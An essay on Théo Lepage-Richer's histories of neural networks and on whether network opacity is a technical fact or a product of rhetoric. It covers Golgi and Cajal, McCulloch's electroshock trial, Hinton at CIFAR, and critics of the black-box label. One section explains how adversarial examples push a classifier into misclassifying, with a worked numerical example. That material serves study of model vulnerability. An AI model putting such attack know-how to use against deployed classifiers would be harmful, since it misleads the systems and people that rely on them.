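# Théo Lepage-Richer on opacity and the black box in deep learning

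## What it means to call a neural network opaque, and what Lepage-Richer has written

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly one unit affects another. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. Deep learning uses networks with several layers of units between input and output, and today's chatbots, image recognisers and translation programs all depend on it. Engineers, journalists and philosophers often describe such networks as opaque, or as black boxes, meaning that data go in and answers come out, but nobody can follow what happens in between.

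Théo Lepage-Richer is a media historian who writes about the origins of neural networks. In *Neural Networks*, Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) argue that people came to see the network as a picture of the brain through sustained efforts at persuasion, and that nothing in the networks themselves required that picture. One could similarly argue that the opacity of neural networks is a product of history and rhetoric, not an intrinsic fact about them. Lepage-Richer's texts can show whether Lepage-Richer makes this argument, but judging whether it is right means looking at networks themselves, and it helps to start with one small enough to read.

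### A network that anyone can read

A simple neural network can have two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Each input feeds two units in the middle, A and B, which engineers call hidden units because they are neither input nor output. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. If the total reaches its threshold, the unit fires, meaning it sends a 1. Otherwise it sends a 0. In this example, all four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are 1, A's threshold is 1, and B's threshold is 2. The output unit receives A's signal with a weight of 1 and B's with a weight of −1, and its threshold is 1.

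| Inputs | Sum of inputs | A (threshold 1) | B (threshold 2) | A minus B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output fires when exactly one input is on. This network is not opaque, because it has only nine numbers (six weights and three thresholds) and every part has a plain meaning in English. A stands for "at least one", B for "both", and the output for "at least one but not both".

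Even this small task requires hidden units. Suppose the inputs fed the output directly, with weights *u* and *v* and a threshold *t*. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* is above 0. It must fire for either input alone, so *u* and *v* are each at least *t*. But then *u* + *v* is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the output fires when both inputs are on, when it should stay off. In larger networks, the hidden units are the part people find hard to follow.

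A second network can produce the same outputs in a different way. In this one, A fires only when the first input is on and the second is off (weights 1 and −1, threshold 1), B does the reverse, and the output fires if either A or B does. Its inputs and outputs match the table above, so someone who could only feed in inputs and watch outputs, which is what "black box" strictly means, could never tell the two networks apart. Someone with the weights could do it in a minute. Being a black box is therefore different from being opaque, since a system can be simple but closed to inspection, or have every weight visible and still be something nobody can follow.

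A researcher with a large model is in the second of those situations. The arithmetic has barely changed. In a 2019 interview that Suchman quotes in the 2024 book, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave much the same recipe of multiplying, adding and checking the sum, and then said to wire up "a gazillion of those with a gazillion squared weights". But a language model of modest size has seven billion weights, and a person reading one per second would need more than 200 years to get through them. The table of cases would also be too long to write out, since a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, can take about 10^236 forms.

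Size cannot be the only reason a network is opaque, though. In *Opening the Black Box*, David Martens gives the example of a formula that predicts house prices by adding up weighted features such as the number of bedrooms and the floor area. A patient person could read such a formula line by line even if it had ten thousand weights, because every weight belongs to something with a name. Hidden units have no names after training. Often a unit does not even stand for one thing, because a network may encode a thing as a pattern across many units (a distributed representation), with each unit taking part in many patterns. A unit in a large network may therefore have no short meaning like the three-word one given for A above, and reading the parts one by one stops working.

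### Several things called opacity

Opacity here means the condition of a system whose workings people cannot follow, whatever the cause. The sociologist Jenna Burrell's much-cited 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three causes: companies and states keep systems secret on purpose, most people lack the technical training to read code, and machine learning at a useful scale works in a way that does not match human styles of reasoning. The first two can make even the small network opaque, since a firm could keep the nine numbers secret, and a person who has never met a weighted sum would struggle to understand the table. A trained researcher who has every weight of a large model faces only the third.

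The historical thesis is easy to defend for some causes of opacity and hard to defend for others. Few people would dispute that trade secrecy has a history, or that societies decide who learns to program. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, also notes that people in power may use opacity to justify a biased result. If the thesis covered only such cases, it would be true but not very interesting. It is more interesting, and harder to defend, as a claim about why a network is opaque even to a researcher with full access to it.

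The philosopher Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), writing about computer simulation, called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether to trust the result. In a March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, a process is opaque when whoever has to act cannot survey, in time, the steps that lead from a known input to a known and useful output. On this reading the ignorance is mostly practical, and depends on how much effort surveying the steps would take relative to the value of the output. Physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which reach an answer through many random trials, although some of these were inscrutable in practice. Human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that where nobody can remove the opacity, computational science should stop insisting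 on transparency and improve its models by trial and error.

If Humphreys is right, "intrinsic" is not quite the right word, because opacity is a relation between a process and a person. The small network can be opaque to a child and transparent to a student, and a large one might be opaque to everyone alive today but less so to someone with better tools. This supports the historian less than it seems to, because opacity can depend on what an observer is able to understand without depending on the rhetoric used to describe the network.

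Some philosophers attribute opacity to the networks themselves. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Anders Søgaard asks which of five common properties of deep networks suffice for each of two kinds of opacity, and concludes that each kind stems from only one of the five. A historian could accept this and still explain why engineers chose to build networks with those properties, but could not treat the opacity as merely a matter of reputation.

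Two bodies of work address the problem, and writers often treat them as one. Interpretability is research that tries to find out how a trained model produces its outputs. Ideally, it would recover something like "A means at least one" from a network that nobody designed by hand. Explainable AI consists of methods that give people reasons for a model's individual outputs, often without describing its inner workings. CNIL's *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, a guide from the French data protection authority, separates methods that draw on a model's weights from methods that treat the network as a black box. One technique in the guide looks for training examples that produced internal activity similar to that of the input in question. It found the likely reason a network got some handwritten digits wrong, which was that a badly formed 8 and 9 lay closer to a 3 and a 4. This is useful to know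 about the error but falls far short of explaining the computation, and a person could collect thousands of such reasons while the network stayed as opaque as before.

### Lepage-Richer's works

Lepage-Richer came to neural networks from cultural studies, with a first degree from McGill University in Montreal (2013) and a master's from Goldsmiths in London (2014), and then completed a doctorate in Brown University's department of modern culture and media in 2023. According to Brown's short profile, *Théo Lepage-Richer*, the dissertation dealt with the history and epistemology of neural networks and followed a "neural imaginary" through early neurophysiology, post-war cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines) and late twentieth-century computer science. Lepage-Richer then held a postdoctoral fellowship on the environmental politics of computing in Canada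 at the University of Toronto Mississauga.

Three publications are relevant. *Adversariality in Machine Learning Systems*, a chapter in a 2021 collection on the cultural life of machine learning, uses the idea that knowledge comes from overcoming an adversary to connect 1940s cybernetics with current research on inputs that fool image classifiers.

The second, *States of computing* (Lepage-Richer and McKelvey, 2022), is about government. It uses Canada as a critical case of states that turn to AI to improve how their bureaucracies work. Lepage-Richer and the communication scholar Fenwick McKelvey compare two prime ministers, Pierre Elliott Trudeau and his son Justin, who each hoped that new information technology would make government more intelligent. They argue that theories of government shaped AI in Canada as much as computing research did. The book repeats this pattern of argument, showing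 that a technology that looks like pure engineering carries somebody's idea of good organisation. But the article is about what governments wanted from AI, which need not make a program's weights any harder to read.

The third is the 2024 book. All three authors signed the introduction. Lepage-Richer alone wrote the first chapter, "Neural Media", on the histologist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and Hinton. Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal, a scholar of media and literature, wrote the second, on how scientists use science fiction and online courses to think and to win over the public. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, wrote the third, which discusses Hinton alongside the neuroscientist Gillian Einstein. Dhaliwal calls Lepage-Richer the volume's "editor-in-chief" in the acknowledgements, but that is no reason to credit Lepage-Richer with Suchman's arguments.

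### Where the texts mention opacity

The word "opacity" occurs once in the book, in the joint introduction, where Dhaliwal and colleagues call the neural network a model "known for its complexity, opacity, and reliance on large-scale computing infrastructures". The sentence is mainly about the surprising amount of popular attention that neural networks receive. Despite the words "known for", it seems to treat opacity as a real property and not only a reputation. It lists opacity with the other traits without distinguishing it from them, and Lepage-Richer's own chapter treats one of those traits, the reliance on expensive chips and large infrastructures, as fact.

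"Opaque" also occurs once, in Lepage-Richer's chapter, where it describes schizophrenia, a condition that resisted psychiatric theory in the 1940s. "Black box" does not occur at all, and Dhaliwal's chapter contains none of these terms. The closest description of a black box is near the end of Suchman's chapter, where the neuroscientist Einstein tells Suchman in an interview that the middle layers of an artificial network determine its output "in unaccountable ways". Lepage-Richer has no part in that interview.

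The vocabulary of explanation is more common, but it refers to what neural networks were meant to explain. Lepage-Richer concludes that in all three historical episodes people used neural networks to "manage, more than explain" the processes that the networks were supposed to account for. The network fell short as an explanation of the brain, mental illness or intelligence. When people complain that a network is opaque, they mean that the network itself needs explaining.

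Two other passages come closer, but they point to different conclusions. In the introduction, Dhaliwal and colleagues write that the image of neural networks as universal machines "obfuscates the politics" involved in presenting them as the meeting point of human and machine intelligence. They add that a network could just as well appear on paper as a series of matrices or as a tree of weighted branches. This fits the thesis that rhetoric conceals, but here it conceals politics. Rewriting a model with seven billion weights as matrices would make it look less like a brain but leave the weights unchanged. In "Neural Media", Lepage-Richer describes backpropagation, the method from the 1980s that adjusts weights to reduce the difference between actual and desired output. In an early trial, a network learned to associate 20 pairs of random strings of ten binary digits. Lepage-Richer takes this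 as an example of a task that a whole network performs "without being reducible to any of its individual components". That is very nearly the technical reason why large networks are hard to read, and Lepage-Richer reports it as a fact about how the method works.

Outside the book, Lepage-Richer does not appear to have devoted an essay or talk to opacity or the black box, and no title in Lepage-Richer's list of publications mentions either. The 2021 chapter is the most likely place to find such an argument because its subtitle includes "the limits of knowledge", but its abstract is about how researchers came to define knowledge rather than why they cannot follow a trained network.

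The thesis that history and rhetoric produce the opacity of neural networks is an inference from Lepage-Richer's work, not Lepage-Richer's own statement. The 2024 book offers evidence that people chose to describe networks as brains and that this choice served particular interests. The inference also requires evidence, which the book does not supply, that researchers cannot follow networks because of this choice, or because of another choice with its own history, and that they could follow them under a different one.

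## How Lepage-Richer's histories treat what is not understood

Lepage-Richer's 2021 chapter comes closest to a general account of why some things resist understanding. In it, Lepage-Richer criticizes the usual history of neural networks, in which Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts introduce them in the 1940s and the idea then steadily improves. Lepage-Richer argues instead that the early networks and the current ones share an "adversarial epistemology", a habit of treating knowledge as the result of overcoming an assumed adversary. In this account, the habit took hold when the cyberneticists adopted neural networks. Lepage-Richer traces it from McCulloch and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worried about "the evils of knowledge", to recent research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them.

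### Wiener's two devils

Wiener had a practical reason to think about opponents. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, he offered help to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, and then spent several years on a device to predict an enemy aircraft's position a few moments ahead. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Najafi and Galison (2003) note that the device's success depended partly on the kind of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit. The gunners could not question the pilot or inspect the controls and had only the plane's track, so for their purposes the pilot and plane together were a black box in the strict sense.

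After the war, Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, described science as a game against "the arch-enemy, disorganization" and asked which of two devils this enemy was. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion that saw the world as a battle between good and evil powers, bluffs and changes its methods once somebody has worked them out. The Augustinian devil, named after the theologian who held that evil is only the absence of good, is plain disorder. It can be extremely hard to understand, but it does not resist being understood, and what a scientist learns about it remains valid. Wiener thought nature was the Augustinian devil. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* connects the passage to a wider aim of cybernetics, which was to answer the uncertainty that had entered science.

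Wiener's distinction also helps sort kinds of opacity. A trained network whose weights are open to inspection is mostly an Augustinian problem, because studying the weights does not change them. A company that hides its weights is closer to the Manichaean devil, and so is a person who designs inputs to fool a model.

*Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2015), which Lepage-Richer cites, gives a simple account of how such inputs work. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker shifts each input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the unit's sum, so all 1,000 add 1. In a picture, a change of 0.01 per pixel may be too small to see, but a change of 1 in the sum can be enough to alter the answer. Random shifts of the same size would mostly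 cancel out, typically moving the sum by only about 0.03.

In general, the attacker can change the sum by the number of inputs times the average size of the weights times the size of the shift. More inputs therefore make the attack stronger without making any single change more visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks closely resemble plain weighted sums. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was the networks' complexity and nonlinearity.

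Buckner (2020) relates this vulnerability to the worry that deep networks are black boxes. The linear account suggests that the vulnerability can be explained even if the network remains opaque in other ways. Anyone can work out by multiplication why the sum moved by 1, without knowing what any hidden unit stands for. An attacker with the weights can also calculate the shifts without that knowledge, and some attacks don't even need the weights.

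Lepage-Richer's description fits research on adversarial examples well. In a 2019 guide that Lepage-Richer cites, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to test a defence against attackers who know how it works, which more or less assumes a Manichaean devil. The description fits the study of a network's weights less well, because the researcher has no opponent there. It is also harder to establish a historical link to Wiener than a resemblance. Engineers who protect systems against fraud or intrusion have to assume an opponent, and they would presumably do so even if Wiener had never written about devils.

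### One stain, two theories of the brain

In the 2024 chapter "Neural Media", Lepage-Richer turns from adversaries to three occasions when people offered neural networks as a solution to the problem of intelligence. The first was in nineteenth-century histology, the study of tissues under the microscope. In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi published a method of soaking thin slices of brain in potassium dichromate, then silver nitrate, which blackened the tissue and made its finest structures visible. Golgi saw a continuous "diffuse nervous network", but Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and saw separate cells, which he called "fully autonomous physiological units" in 1888.

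The stain could not show whether Golgi or Cajal was right. Dhaliwal and colleagues write that there is little reason to think Cajal's images were more accurate than Golgi's, and that conclusive pictures of the gaps between neurons came only in 1955. They attribute Cajal's earlier victory to other factors, including his closeness to medical practice, the demonstrations he gave on both sides of the Atlantic, and the supporters he gathered in other countries.

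According to Lepage-Richer, Golgi, who had trained as a psychiatrist, wanted his theory to provide a physical basis for mental illness. Cajal wanted his to explain human development, which he thought about in terms of the race science of his day. As a medical officer in Cuba during its first war of independence, he had ranked the island's population by supposed racial qualities, with Spaniards from Spain at the top. Meanwhile, better microscopes were showing that human brains looked essentially identical at that scale, whatever group they came from, so the assumed differences in intelligence had no visible basis. The connections between neurons could still be proposed as the basis because nobody could yet see them properly. Cajal wrote that the larger brains of certain human groups were a sign of lower intelligence, since more neurons meant "imperfect connections" among them.

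Cajal's theory of fine differences between European and non-European brains is Lepage-Richer's best example of an assumption filling a gap in knowledge. In 1910 Cajal served on a public commission on health in Spain's remaining African colonies. He proposed medical brigades to find and eliminate diseases, much as soldiers hunted for hidden enemies. The commission's report included studies of infected tissue, almost all of them about the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. None documented the differences Cajal had theorised, but the policy of managing colonised people went ahead without that evidence.

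### McCulloch's electroshock trial

McCulloch began as a psychiatrist, and Lepage-Richer argues that histories of computing overlook how much his networks owed to that work. In early experiments, he cut into cats' brains to study the effects of injury. Later, at Yale, he and the physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne put small amounts of strychnine, a poison that stimulates nerve cells, into monkeys' brains and measured how activity in one region changed the readings in others. The 1943 paper with Pitts left out this biology and reduced neurons to units that are either on or off, joined by logical relations such as "and", "or" and "not". Lepage-Richer points out that the paper also had a medical aim. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that "diseased mentality" could be understood in terms of neurophysiology, without relying on patients' own accounts.

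Schizophrenia, which Lepage-Richer calls "so opaque", was especially hard to explain. By the early 1940s, half of the psychiatric institutions in the United States were using electroshock therapy, though nobody had a strong theory of why it should work. McCulloch thought his model might provide one, since it already described the brain as a system of signals. In 1944 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a funder of medical research, paid for a trial at the Illinois Neuropsychiatric Institute.

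The trial involved 25 patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, who received shocks three times a week over several years, with about 150 sessions each in the first year. McCulloch looked for chemical traces of electrical changes in the brain in the patients' blood and urine, rather than measuring those changes directly. After a year some patients had improved and others had not. McCulloch concluded that schizophrenia was two diseases, a distinction that later work disproved. He believed that the patients who improved had a faulty neural system that processed outside information badly, and that the rest had a faulty metabolism that disturbed the transmission of signals. For the second group he recommended insulin or carbon dioxide to change the chemistry of the brain.

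The uneven results could have counted against the theory that schizophrenia was a fault in neural organisation, but McCulloch used them to define a new disease, which then justified more treatment. Lepage-Richer objects that McCulloch came close to defining illnesses by the treatments they responded to. Such a theory is hard to refute, because a patient who fails to improve moves into the other category. Lepage-Richer also stresses the harm to the patients, who underwent violent treatments for the sake of a model in which their own descriptions of their condition played no part.

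In this episode the patient's mind was opaque, and the neural network was supposed to make it clear. The networks of 1943 were about as readable as the nine-number example with hidden units A and B, since McCulloch and Pitts chose every connection and could say what it did. Long before neural networks became hard to follow, people were therefore using them to manage something they did not understand.

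### Hinton and the Canadian research network

The third episode is about institutions. In 1982 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started an AI programme with little money, and its researchers were scattered across Canada. Fellows stayed at their own universities, gave up their usual duties there and had to collaborate. Geoffrey Hinton joined after moving to Toronto in the later 1980s. Lepage-Richer sees the institute and Hinton's research as facing the same problem of how to get the most out of many simple, connected units.

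A 1987 Canadian government report presented AI as a source of "substitutes" for human expertise. Lepage-Richer reads this as a plan to move knowledge from civil servants to the organisation, which would make individual workers easier to replace. Hinton's publicly funded projects suited this plan. One network picked out the basic sounds of speech, so that people would only need to polish the transcripts. Others read handwritten digits on envelopes or turned hand gestures into computer commands.

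Several of Hinton's colleagues at CIFAR objected that backpropagation, the method for adjusting the weights, did not resemble how the brain works. The objection did little harm. By the early 1990s the programme had mostly failed to pass its knowledge to industry, and Hinton's work was a welcome exception. CIFAR increasingly judged its fellows by their partnerships with companies and public bodies. By the mid-1990s many of the original fellows had lost their places, and most of their replacements worked on neural networks and their applications.

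This is the most useful part of the chapter for a historical account of opacity. If an institution rewards methods that work and attract partners, a method that nobody can fully follow may do very well there. But Lepage-Richer does not say that the funders wanted unreadable systems, or that they considered readability at all. Much of the argument also relies on parallels. The chapter describes backpropagation as coinciding with Hinton's appointment, and government as taking shape "in the image of" neural networks. Canadian research policy can help explain why Hinton's approach got money when others lost it, but not how backpropagation works, since Hinton had worked out the method with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams while still employed in the United States.

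Lepage-Richer also looks for the people who prepared the data. Somebody had to format the 768 sound samples behind Hinton's speech recogniser and the 60,000 images used in later work on computer vision, but the technical reports mention these workers only in passing. Lepage-Richer treats this as a symptom of a wider disregard for local, practical knowledge. The omission can also make a model harder to understand. A researcher who wants to know why a classifier confuses two kinds of object may need to know how people chose and sorted the pictures, and the weights contain no record of that. This opacity does have a historical cause, and better notes would have prevented some of it.

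### Managing more than explaining

Lepage-Richer finds the same sequence in all three episodes. People face something they understand poorly, such as human difference, schizophrenia or a scattered workforce. They redescribe it as a structure of simple connected units, and then they act on that structure. They judge success by how well they can control it, and may never explain it. The underlying idea, which Lepage-Richer calls "neurality", is that all mental states reduce to neural structures that can be located. "Neural media" are the objects and techniques that spread this technological view of human biology, psychology and social life. They include neural networks, practices such as neurohacking, and products such as smart devices.

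Lepage-Richer takes part of this framework from the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's notion of an experimental system, a laboratory arrangement that turns a question into something people can work on. Lepage-Richer argues that neural networks temporarily settled disputes about intelligence but left "just enough indeterminacy" to justify further experiments on people. McCulloch's trial is the clearest case, since the patients who did not respond became the reason for trying insulin. On this view, a gap in understanding can be useful to the people in charge, who then have little reason to close it quickly. Something similar may be true of companies that sell models they cannot fully explain, though Lepage-Richer does not draw that conclusion.

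The pattern fits some of the episodes better than others. McCulloch did not need patients' accounts, and the Canadian reports expressed a hope of relying less on skilled staff, so in both cases it is easy to see whose knowledge lost value. In Cajal's case, Lepage-Richer shows that doctors treated colonised people as carriers of disease but does not describe anything those people knew that the doctors ignored. The word "network" also covers cells in a brain, a system of logic and a computer program, and Dhaliwal and colleagues admit that little links these meanings beyond a broad commitment to structure. A sceptic could object that people in power have often managed what they did not understand, whether or not neural networks were involved.

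The introduction also notes that Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who developed the perceptron, an early learning network, drew the same single-layer network in three different ways in a 1961 report. Researchers had not yet agreed on a standard picture, so the brain-like diagram of circles and lines was one option among several. The choice of diagram may well affect what people look for, since a drawing of neurons can lead them to ask what each neuron means. But redrawing a network does not change its connections, just as rewriting a model as matrices does not change its weights.

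Dhaliwal and colleagues make a similar point about a 1989 theorem by Kurt Hornik and colleagues, who proved, roughly, that a network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Many people took this to mean that neural networks capture the essence of whatever they model. Dhaliwal and colleagues reply that the networks are malleable, which is different from being universal. The theorem supports their caution because it shows only that suitable weights exist, not what they would mean to a person reading them.

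### What the origin of an idea can settle

An idea can have disreputable origins and still be true. Cajal believed that neurons are separate cells, and he held this belief together with a belief in a racial hierarchy. Images from 1955 confirmed the first belief but did not support the second. A historian's account of his motives could not have shown which was right, although it does help to explain why he believed both, and why many of his colleagues accepted the first decades before it was proved.

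Dhaliwal and colleagues say they doubt that weighted units are an adequate model of neurons, but they can reply that their main question is how such models "became, and remained, fundamental" to ideas about human and machine intelligence. That is a fair question, and the three episodes partly answer it. The 1955 images do not affect this answer, because a theory can become accepted for social reasons and later turn out to be correct.

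The same reply does not work for the stronger claim about opacity, which could be false even if everything in "Neural Media" is true. If a historian proved that engineers first called networks black boxes to avoid awkward questions, that would be worth knowing, but it would not make the weights any easier for a researcher to understand.

Robert Maddox-Harle, reviewing the book for the art and science organisation Leonardo in July 2024, found it "rather disappointing" but praised its "excellent scholarship". The review is short and not always reliable, since it places the wartime psychiatry of the 1940s in the early nineteenth century, but its main complaint is sound. Maddox-Harle wanted at least two more chapters on the neural networks of 2024 and thought the cultural history had little bearing on current controversies about deep learning. Maddox-Harle concluded that Lucy Suchman's closing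 chapter "saves the book" in this respect.

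## Suchman and other critics of the black-box description

Lucy Suchman wrote the last chapter of the book by Dhaliwal and colleagues, the one that Maddox-Harle admired. She asks what scientists do when the likeness between brains and computers breaks down. She compares Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, with Gillian Einstein, who runs a laboratory there for cognitive neuroscience, gender and health. The chapter is mostly about brains and mentions opacity only briefly. Other scholars of media and technology have attacked the idea of the black box directly. The semiotician Massimo Leone, for example, comes much closer than Lepage-Richer to saying that rhetoric creates the mystery.

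### Hinton's two answers

Suchman's main evidence about Hinton is the 2019 interview with Nick Thompson, then the editor of *Wired*. Hinton called the units of a network "very loosely models of neurons". When Thompson asked when he had realised that this was roughly how the brain works, Hinton answered that it was "always designed as that". Later Thompson pressed him about a technique with no counterpart in the brain, and Hinton said that he was not trying to model the brain at all and that his work was "neuro-inspired, not a neural model". Earlier in the conversation he had said, "we are neural nets. Anything we can do they can do."

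Suchman accepts that something can be both a model and an inspiration. She objects that Hinton can make the strong claim and then fall back on the weak one when questioned. This is easy to do because "neuron" can mean a cell or a step in a calculation. "Learning" is similarly ambiguous. In a network it means only the adjustment of weights, but Hinton went on from there to discuss how computer assistants might educate children.

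One interview is a small sample, and people speak loosely to journalists. This one could also make neural networks seem either more or less opaque. A reader who takes hidden units for brain cells may expect them to be just as mysterious and give up on understanding them, though Suchman does not make this argument. But the interview also includes Hinton's recipe for a single unit, which is about as clear as such an account can be.

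Lepage-Richer and Suchman agree that the comparison with the brain is hard to dislodge. Lepage-Richer shows that colleagues' objections did Hinton's career little harm, and Suchman shows how Hinton answers such objections.

### The charge of cognitivism

Suchman thinks the comparison survives because of cognitivism, the theory that intelligence consists of representations in the mind that correspond to a world outside it. If the theory is right, a brain takes in inputs, processes them and produces outputs, and a computer could do the same job. In this theory, bodies, other people and history count only as sources of input. Suchman sides with anthropologists and feminist theorists who hold that knowledge grows out of living in a particular place with particular people.

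She brings the same charge against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People who hear the definition know at once whether they have one, without needing thousands of examples. He attributes this to an ability to represent abstract relationships, which he thinks neural networks lack, and he recommends combining them with older AI methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Suchman replies that the word made her think of her own "very lively and embodied sisters". In her view, a hybrid would not solve the problem, because both kinds of AI recast thinking as computation before the research begins and so have more in common than their supporters admit.

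The reply does not fully answer Marcus's point, because a person with no sisters can apply the definition just as easily. Some of the chapter's evidence is also out of date. Suchman follows Marcus in calling neural networks brittle and lacking in common sense, but the networks have improved a great deal since then. The charge of cognitivism could still hold, because even a very capable network works on data that somebody has prepared.

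Marcus's example of a network trained to play the video game Breakout is more useful for thinking about black boxes. The network became famous for having "realized" that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus points out that it had no notion of walls or tunnels and worked only with pixel values. People who saw only its play had supplied their own explanation.

### Einstein's wider nervous system

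Einstein wondered whether female genital cutting, a traditional practice in parts of north-east and west Africa, alters the central nervous system, along with how women walk, carry themselves and experience the world. Nobody had investigated this, so she worked with fourteen Somali-Canadian women, whom she regarded as colleagues rather than subjects. She began each conversation by saying that she was interested in the woman's brain. The results confirmed effects throughout the body, including those Einstein had expected. But standard pain scores, physiological measurements and long interviews did not match in any simple way, and the women did not see themselves as disabled or unwell.

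Suchman thinks this is a better way to respond when a model reaches its limits. Einstein brings in hormones, the rest of the body and the person's circumstances, and she also claims less. She says that a finding about one type of neuron in ageing female rats without ovaries is not really evidence about the same type of neuron in another species of rodent. Hinton's "anything we can do they can do" sounds reckless by comparison. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because Einstein is trying to explain living bodies and Hinton is mostly trying to build something that works, which an engineer can do almost as well without likening it to the brain.

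Einstein's comments on artificial networks are the part of the chapter most relevant to opacity. Neuroscientists like to think they know which kinds of neuron are in each layer of the cortex and where those neurons send their signals. Einstein says the builders of artificial networks don't need to know this kind of thing, because "back propagation doesn't require that we understand the details" between input and output. This claim is narrower than her remark that the middle layers work "in unaccountable ways". It means that people can train a network without understanding it, and leaves open whether they could understand it if they tried.

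It also suggests a historical explanation that neither Suchman nor Lepage-Richer develops. A field that can make progress without looking inside its networks has less reason to look. That might explain some of the neglect, but it would not show how hard it is to look inside them. Einstein also acknowledges that she is commenting on a field that is not her own.

Suchman does borrow one idea from Lepage-Richer, the "adversarial epistemology" of the 2021 chapter. She applies it to a brain "that hides its secrets" and to the rival camps who have fought since the 1960s over how to uncover them. The brain is also the secretive object in Lepage-Richer's histories.

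### One name for many things

A year before the book, Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asked why people who disagree about almost everything else about AI still agree that it is a thing. She defines AI as a label for techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets by adjusting parameters. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, she blames "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Journalists, policymakers and the public are unsure what the term refers to and assume that somebody else knows. In her view, even controversy reinforces the idea that AI is a single thing, because every argument about AI assumes it.

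Suchman is writing here about AI in general, but her point also applies to the claim that "AI is a black box". People who say this treat secrecy and complexity as one problem, although publishing a model's weights would solve only the problem of secrecy.

### Arguments about the word

Sudmann (2018), in *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*, follows the historian Philipp von Hilgers in tracing the term "black box" to the magnetron, a component of Second World War radar. By 1961 Wiener was using the term in its strict sense.

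In *Neither Black nor Box*, Bucher (2018) advises researchers not to fear the black box. In an earlier version of the chapter, she grants that the metaphor is useful for pointing out how hard algorithms are to know, but calls it a distraction from more pressing questions. She objects to the term and to the excuse it gives researchers for not starting. Cao (2019), reviewing the book in which the later version appears, explains that Bucher opposes the assumption that algorithms are unknowable because they are legally protected or too complex. In *If…Then*, Bucher (2018) draws her evidence from Facebook's news feed, its users' everyday experiences and the working habits of news professionals. Such evidence can show how a feed changes what an editor publishes, which someone reading the code might well miss, but it cannot show how a trained network reaches an output.

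Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle, who edited the collection containing Lepage-Richer's 2021 chapter, also call the label "black box" counterproductive, though they grant that it is difficult to know what happens inside a network. Contributing to the collection does not imply that Lepage-Richer shares their view.

### Magic that works

Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, are more interested in what people gain by sounding mystified. They describe how people claim superhuman accuracy for deep learning while admitting that nobody can fully explain it. Both researchers and marketers talk this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the success of deep learning "still a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy. After the program AlphaGo made an unexpected move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a reporter called the move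 beautiful and Lee said he was speechless.

Campolo and Crawford borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought the modern world was "disenchanted" because people believed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, but the people who build it describe it as magic.

Their most worrying example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simpler statistical model was used to predict orientation from them. The predictions were right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski could not say exactly why. They suggested that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and called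 their results consistent with a disputed theory about hormones before birth.

The simpler model is essentially a weighted sum, like Martens's formula for house prices, so anyone could read its weights. But the 4,096 scores have no names. Campolo and Crawford accept that this sort of gap is real. They object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation and drew attention away from choices people had made, such as using only white faces and only two genders.

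They also argue that enchanted talk shields the makers of these systems from responsibility, since people cannot be expected to answer for something that nobody understands. Their quotations show convincingly that people talk this way. Their evidence that such talk shields anyone is weaker, because they do not describe any company that escaped blame by calling its product mysterious. They also dispel the mystery of AlphaGo too quickly when they say that it analysed every possible move, which no computer could do in Go.

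They think better interpretability may not solve the problem, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to someone the system has classified. Their phrase "power without knowledge" is close to Lepage-Richer's conclusion about managing something without explaining it. But McCulloch could not explain schizophrenia, whereas Wang and Kosinski could not explain the output of their own model.

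### Google's clouds with eyes

Leone (2024), in *Semiotics of the black box*, suspects that the mystery surrounding AI images is "not due to intrinsic technical causes" but to the way companies present their research. The black-box metaphor may serve to protect "the real black box", industrial secrecy. Lepage-Richer does not accuse technology companies of cultivating mystery to guard their secrets, though a reader might attribute a similar thesis to Lepage-Richer.

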